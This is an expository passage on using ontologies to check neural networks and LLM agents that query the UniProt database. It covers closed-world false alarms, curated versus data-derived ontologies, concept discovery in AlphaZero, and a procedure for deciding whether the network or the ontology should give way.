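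Pitarch and colleagues compared the Gene Ontology with the interactome, the network of interactions between proteins, on the assumption that proteins involved in the same process should lie close together there. They report that most of the ontology's terms and links passed this test. However, some terms that are close together in the ontology had proteins that lay far apart in the interactome, and some unrelated terms had proteins that lay close together. Glass and Girvan (2015), in *Finding New Order in Biological Functions*, regrouped the ontology's terms by the genes that biologists had assigned to them, and got an alternative to the official hierarchy. Neither grouping has to be wrong, so it makes little sense to calculate an error rate from the differences between them.

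### How a closed-world check turns silence into an error

Orzechowski and colleagues use a small invented ontology to illustrate the problem with gaps. In it, only people have birth dates and birthplaces, and no city is a person. The data list Dublin as a city and include its population, but the ontology has no population property. A language model then writes three database queries.

| Question | What the query looks up | Result of the check | Is the check right? |
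|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flag | Yes, a city can't have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag | No, the query is correct |
| Who founded Dublin? | People whose birthplace is Dublin | Pass | No, this finds people born there |

The population query breaks no axiom, but the check flags it because an additional closed-world rule requires every property in a query to appear in the ontology. The check therefore raises a false alarm for every correct answer about a city's population. Under an open-world reading, the missing property would be no reason to flag the query.

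Missing facts in the data cause false alarms in a similar way. Suppose the ontology says that only people have birthplaces, and the data give Mary's birthplace but don't record that she is a person. An OWL reasoner would use the axiom to infer that she is one. A closed-world check of the same axiom would look for the recorded fact, fail to find it and flag the answer.

The closed-world rule is useful because it catches misspelled and invented properties, which are also missing from the ontology. A team can give missing terms a separate verdict, "unknown", and check whether they appear in the data. A property that appears 90,295 times in a database is very unlikely to be a spelling mistake.

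### Three kinds of ontology as checkers

The damage from such false alarms depends on how common they are. Orzechowski and colleagues measured their frequency for seven language models that answered questions by querying the UniProt database. Each model worked as an agent that translated a question into SPARQL, the standard query language for such databases, ran the query and reported an answer. A program then checked the query and its results against an ontology.

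The team compared three kinds of ontology:

- The curated ontology, exactly as UniProt publishes it.
- A data-derived ontology, which lists the combinations of classes and properties that occur at least five times in the database.
- Ontologies that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of the data. For the main comparison, the team replaced all names in the summary with meaningless codes, so that the model couldn't simply recall UniProt's published ontology.

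The researchers registered their main hypotheses and statistical tests before running any test questions. They used 210 questions with known answers, and each model attempted each question three times. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query the program could check, and 15.5% of these were wrong. Because real errors were rare, the researchers also inserted artificial faults, such as a class of the wrong type or an invented identifier, into correct queries. This gave 9,753 faulty queries to compare with 3,630 correct ones.

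The table shows how often each check flagged wrong and correct items. The precision column shows what share of the flags on real answers were correct. The "empty result" check needs no ontology, because it flags any query that returns nothing. In the last row, the agent's own language model judged the answer.

| Check | Wrong real answers flagged | Correct real answers flagged | Precision | Artificial faults flagged | Correct queries flagged |
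|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Model-written, coded names | 5.0% | 1.8% | about 34% | 55–56% | 1.2–1.3% |
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | not comparable | not comparable |

The registered tests used the artificial faults and gave each question equal weight. In these tests, the curated ontology flagged correct queries 8.6 percentage points more often than the data-derived one and 15.7 points more often than the average model-written one. Both differences exceeded 5 points, which the team had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest.

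On real answers, the curated ontology's flags were hardly better than random ones. Random flags would be right 15.5% of the time, because 15.5% of the answers were wrong. The curated ontology's flags were right 17.1% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.3 points worse than random to 6.3 points better. As in the earlier calculation with faulty links, the result depends on how many answers are wrong. On harder questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only about 12% right. On those questions, the curated ontology's flags beat random ones by 8.7 points on UniProt but did no better than random on Rhea.

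The data-derived ontology had an advantage, as the team acknowledges, because the check ran on the same database that had produced the ontology. It therefore could not flag any pattern that occurred there five times. A check can also have a low false-alarm rate because it rarely flags anything. The model-written ontologies with coded names missed 95% of the real answers that were wrong. When Claude saw the original names, results also varied between attempts. One of the three ontologies it wrote caught 43.4% of wrong answers but flagged 24.3% of correct ones.

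Two annotators examined 32 of the false alarms and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 of these, the query used a term missing from the ontology. In the other 11, the check had read an axiom as closed-world. All 28 were therefore flagged because missing information was treated as an error. UniProt's ontology and its data do contradict each other, but those contradictions caused none of these 28 false alarms.

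Switching the checks on in stages shows the same pattern. With the curated ontology, the class-membership checks alone flagged 0.6% of correct answers and 3.1% of wrong ones. Adding domain and range statements raised these figures to 8.8% and 8.0%, so the additional flags were no better than random at picking out wrong answers. Requiring the ontology to include every term raised them to 16.8% and 18.9%. The axioms that make two classes disjoint flagged no new answers, because other checks had already flagged every answer they caught.

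The ontologies did worst on queries that were well formed but had the wrong meaning. None of the three kinds in the table caught any of the 245 faults that changed a query's meaning, for example by replacing the lowest value with the highest. Real errors were often similar. Of the 41 unflagged wrong answers whose error type the annotators agreed on, 34 came from following the wrong relationships through the database or using the wrong filter. The query about who founded Dublin has this kind of error. An engineer who checks a network's concepts against an ontology should expect to miss similar errors, because a network can conform to every is-a relation and still apply the wrong rule.

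### What happened when agents retried

After a flag, the agent had one chance to revise its answer. With the curated ontology, the check flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. The agents fixed 28 of the wrong answers and made 5 of the correct ones wrong, so the check produced a small gain despite its very poor precision. The main drawback was the extra computation, with a median of about 66,000 tokens per retry.

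More accurate flags don't guarantee better final answers. The language model that acted as judge caught twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology at about the same false-alarm rate. But when the agents received its reasons and tried again, they fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. Orzechowski and colleagues don't establish why. An agent may be less likely to reject a plausible argument than a report that a property is missing.

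Telling agents which rule an answer had broken didn't clearly help either. Agents that were told fixed more wrong answers than agents that were only asked to check again, but they also changed more correct answers to wrong ones. Combining the curated and data-derived checks caught three more wrong answers than the curated check alone, but also raised 28 more false alarms.

The curated ontologies did worse on other databases. Across the six models with enough correct answers, Rhea's ontology flagged 23% to 63% of the correct answers, and the ontology of a large private database flagged 56% to 73%. Much of the private data used different names from the ontology, so an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms. The share of correct answers flagged then rose to 70% to 85%, perhaps because more of the axioms applied to the data.

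All of this tests the ontology, not the method of interpreting a network. The queries were explicit text, so nobody had to infer from activations which concepts an agent had used. A check on internal representations would face the same problems with the ontology, plus errors from the probes or the clustering.

### An ontology derived from the data

If a curated ontology fits the data badly, one remedy is to derive an ontology from the data. The best-known example in biology is NeXO, which Dutkowski and colleagues published in 2013. They started from networks of interactions between yeast genes and proteins, in which genes and proteins that work together tend to form clusters. Each cluster became a term, and the term for a smaller cluster inside a larger one became a child of the larger one's term. Pitarch and colleagues report that many NeXO terms correspond to terms in the Gene Ontology,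 while others were new. Other evidence, including experiments on how cells with altered genes respond to chemicals, supported some of the new terms.

A later study built such an ontology for *Candida albicans*, a fungus that infects people, from genes that tend to be active at the same time. *Identifying Candida albicans Gene Networks Involved in Pathogenicity* reports that 75.6% of its 1,366 terms match a term in the Gene Ontology. The new ontology captures 70.6% of the Gene Ontology's terms for parts of the cell, but only 18.1% of its terms for biological processes and 20.9% of those for molecular functions. Genes that work in the same part of a cell are evidently easier to find in this kind of data than genes with the same function. A network feature for a process that this ontology lacks would therefore be very weak evidence of a fault in the network.

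Data also can't supply some kinds of axiom, such as disjointness, which says that nothing can belong to both of two classes. If no item in a database is both an animal and a vehicle, it doesn't follow that nothing could be both. Orzechowski and colleagues left disjointness out of their data-derived ontology. When their language model added disjoint pairs, the number ranged from 73 to 759 across attempts. Someone still has to decide whether a combination that hasn't occurred in the data is impossible.

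An ontology derived from data may not be an independent check on a network trained on the same data. If the network groups horses with frogs because both appear on grass, clustering its training pictures may produce the same group. The ontology and the network would then agree, and the check would miss a background bias that a human-written hierarchy could have revealed.

Agreement between a network and an ontology built from data is stronger evidence when the two draw on different kinds of data. ESM-2 learned from protein sequences, while the original NeXO came largely from interactions between genes and proteins, so agreement between their groupings would be fairly good evidence that both reflect real biology. Geneformer learned from gene activity. If it were compared with an ontology also built from gene activity, as in the *Candida* study, both could reflect the same coincidences in the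 data. It would be safer to use a reference based on a different kind of measurement, and to fix that reference before looking at the network.

Some later methods learn from the human-written ontology instead of working independently of it. In *Integrating Information in Biological Ontologies and Molecular Networks to Infer Novel Terms*, Li and Yip (2016) criticize NeXO and a similar method, CliXO, for ignoring the useful information in existing Gene Ontology terms. Their own method, Unicorn, uses part of the Gene Ontology to learn how to build terms from molecular data. This makes sense for extending the ontology, but the results can't serve as an independent check on it.

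There is some direct evidence that a check detects fewer errors when it isn't independent. In one comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues included an ontology in the agent's instructions and also used it to check the agent's answers. The share of wrong answers caught by the curated check was 14.3 percentage points lower when the agent had been given the curated ontology than when it had been given the data-derived one. The data-derived check showed a smaller drop in the corresponding case. The agents presumably avoided errors that would violate the ontology they had been given, so most of the remaining errors were ones that a check against it couldn't detect. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the earlier concern about networks that engineers train or realign to follow an ontology.

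A data-derived ontology is probably most useful for checking the human-written one. A summary of the data would have shown Rhea's four missing properties and UniProt's integers before anyone used those ontologies to judge an agent. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest that publishers run this comparison before each release.

### Concepts that people have not named

A network may also have learned something useful that no ontology contains. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because people have studied the game for centuries and the strength of a new idea can be measured in play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's activations for concepts that people don't have.

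They couldn't train probes, since nobody had labels for unknown concepts. They used the program's own choices instead. While AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a direction v in activation space that separates the preferred continuation from a worse one:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

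Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activation vectors after t steps of the preferred and worse continuations. Keeping the sum small makes most entries of v zero, so the concept involves few neurons. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid.

This procedure returns a vector for almost any pair of continuations, so bad candidates have to be filtered out. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers showed examples of it to another AI agent and measured whether the agent then chose better moves in similar positions. To test whether it was new, they compared how well activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reproduce the vector. The study's earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues,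 2023), reports that the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that called for these concepts, before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
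| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the fourth solved only one more position than before. With four players, it is also hard to tell whether they learned a concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the players' comments suggested that they understood the plans, and the agent in the teachability test had also improved.

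The concepts may be partly familiar to people. In one position where most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook, AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe this roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it. They also note that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in unusual ways. An ontology could perhaps include some of them as combinations of existing classes, much as concept induction describes a neuron as "mountain and bushes".

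In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in deep ones. They conclude that the representations the network uses to win games drift away from human thinking.

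Another possible explanation is that a deep layer drops information about the centre because the network has already selected a move, in which case a new concept need not have replaced it. The same network plays far worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. When Lomasov and colleagues trained the most accurate type of probe on ordinary chess and tested it on this variant, it lost 4 to 11 points. So a network with an unfamiliar representation can play well in one setting and badly in another, and only testing its play shows which.

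Researchers called AlphaZero's concepts knowledge only after the concepts had passed such tests. An unnamed concept in a driver-assistance network should be tested in a similar way, for example by checking whether another model recognizes obstacles better in new pictures after learning from examples of the concept. Without such evidence, a feature that matches nothing in the ontology could be a discovery, a background bias or noise.

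### Deciding what should give way

When a network and an ontology disagree, a team needs a fixed order of tests, because people are tempted to stop at the most convenient explanation. It makes sense to test the ontology first, since this doesn't require access to the network and a single gap in the ontology can cause many false alarms.

1. Check whether the ontology really rules out what the network does. A reasoner can add the network's link to the ontology on the open-world reading and look for a contradiction. If there is none, the team records the link as unknown and asks an expert whether to add it.
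2. Check the relevant axioms against labelled data, a second ontology and an expert's judgment. If correctly labelled examples break the axiom, as UniProt's integers did, the reference should give way. If competent sources disagree, the team should mark the axiom as disputed and not count violations of it as faults.
3. Read the network in a second way, and compare both readings with an untrained network. If the mismatch disappears, the first reading was unreliable.
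4. Test whether the grouping causes errors, by changing the backgrounds of new pictures and altering the activations involved. If it does, the network should give way.
5. If the network makes no more errors than before, decide whether the ontology's principle matters for the task. If it doesn't, the team can accept the grouping as an exception and write down why.

Suppose a network's class tree puts bats under "bird", while the reference puts them under "mammal" and states that nothing is both. The two contradict each other even if the reference is incomplete, and zoologists agree with the reference. The team then has to check whether the tree reflects how the network represents the animal, since a vector for the word "bat" may partly reflect baseball bats. If photographs of the animal also end up among the birds, the next step is to test the network's behaviour. The grouping may be harmless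 or even useful in a camera that stops a wind turbine whenever a flying animal comes near. If the network is used in a survey that counts bats and birds separately, the team should check how many bats it counts as birds, and retrain it if there are many.

Some cases will remain unresolved after all five tests. Orzechowski and colleagues gave two annotators the correct answer, the agent's query and the ontology, and asked whether a wrong answer followed from something in the ontology. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People who have to infer a network's concepts from its activations will have less information. If a wrong decision could hurt someone, the team should restrict the network's use until it has resolved the case.

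The team also needs a rule for changing the ontology, because any network will pass if its developers can revise the ontology after each mismatch. They should change an axiom only on evidence that doesn't come from the network they are testing, then repeat the whole comparison with the new version and report how many axioms they changed. They can also set aside part of the ontology at the start, such as a third of the classes, and use it unrevised for a final check.
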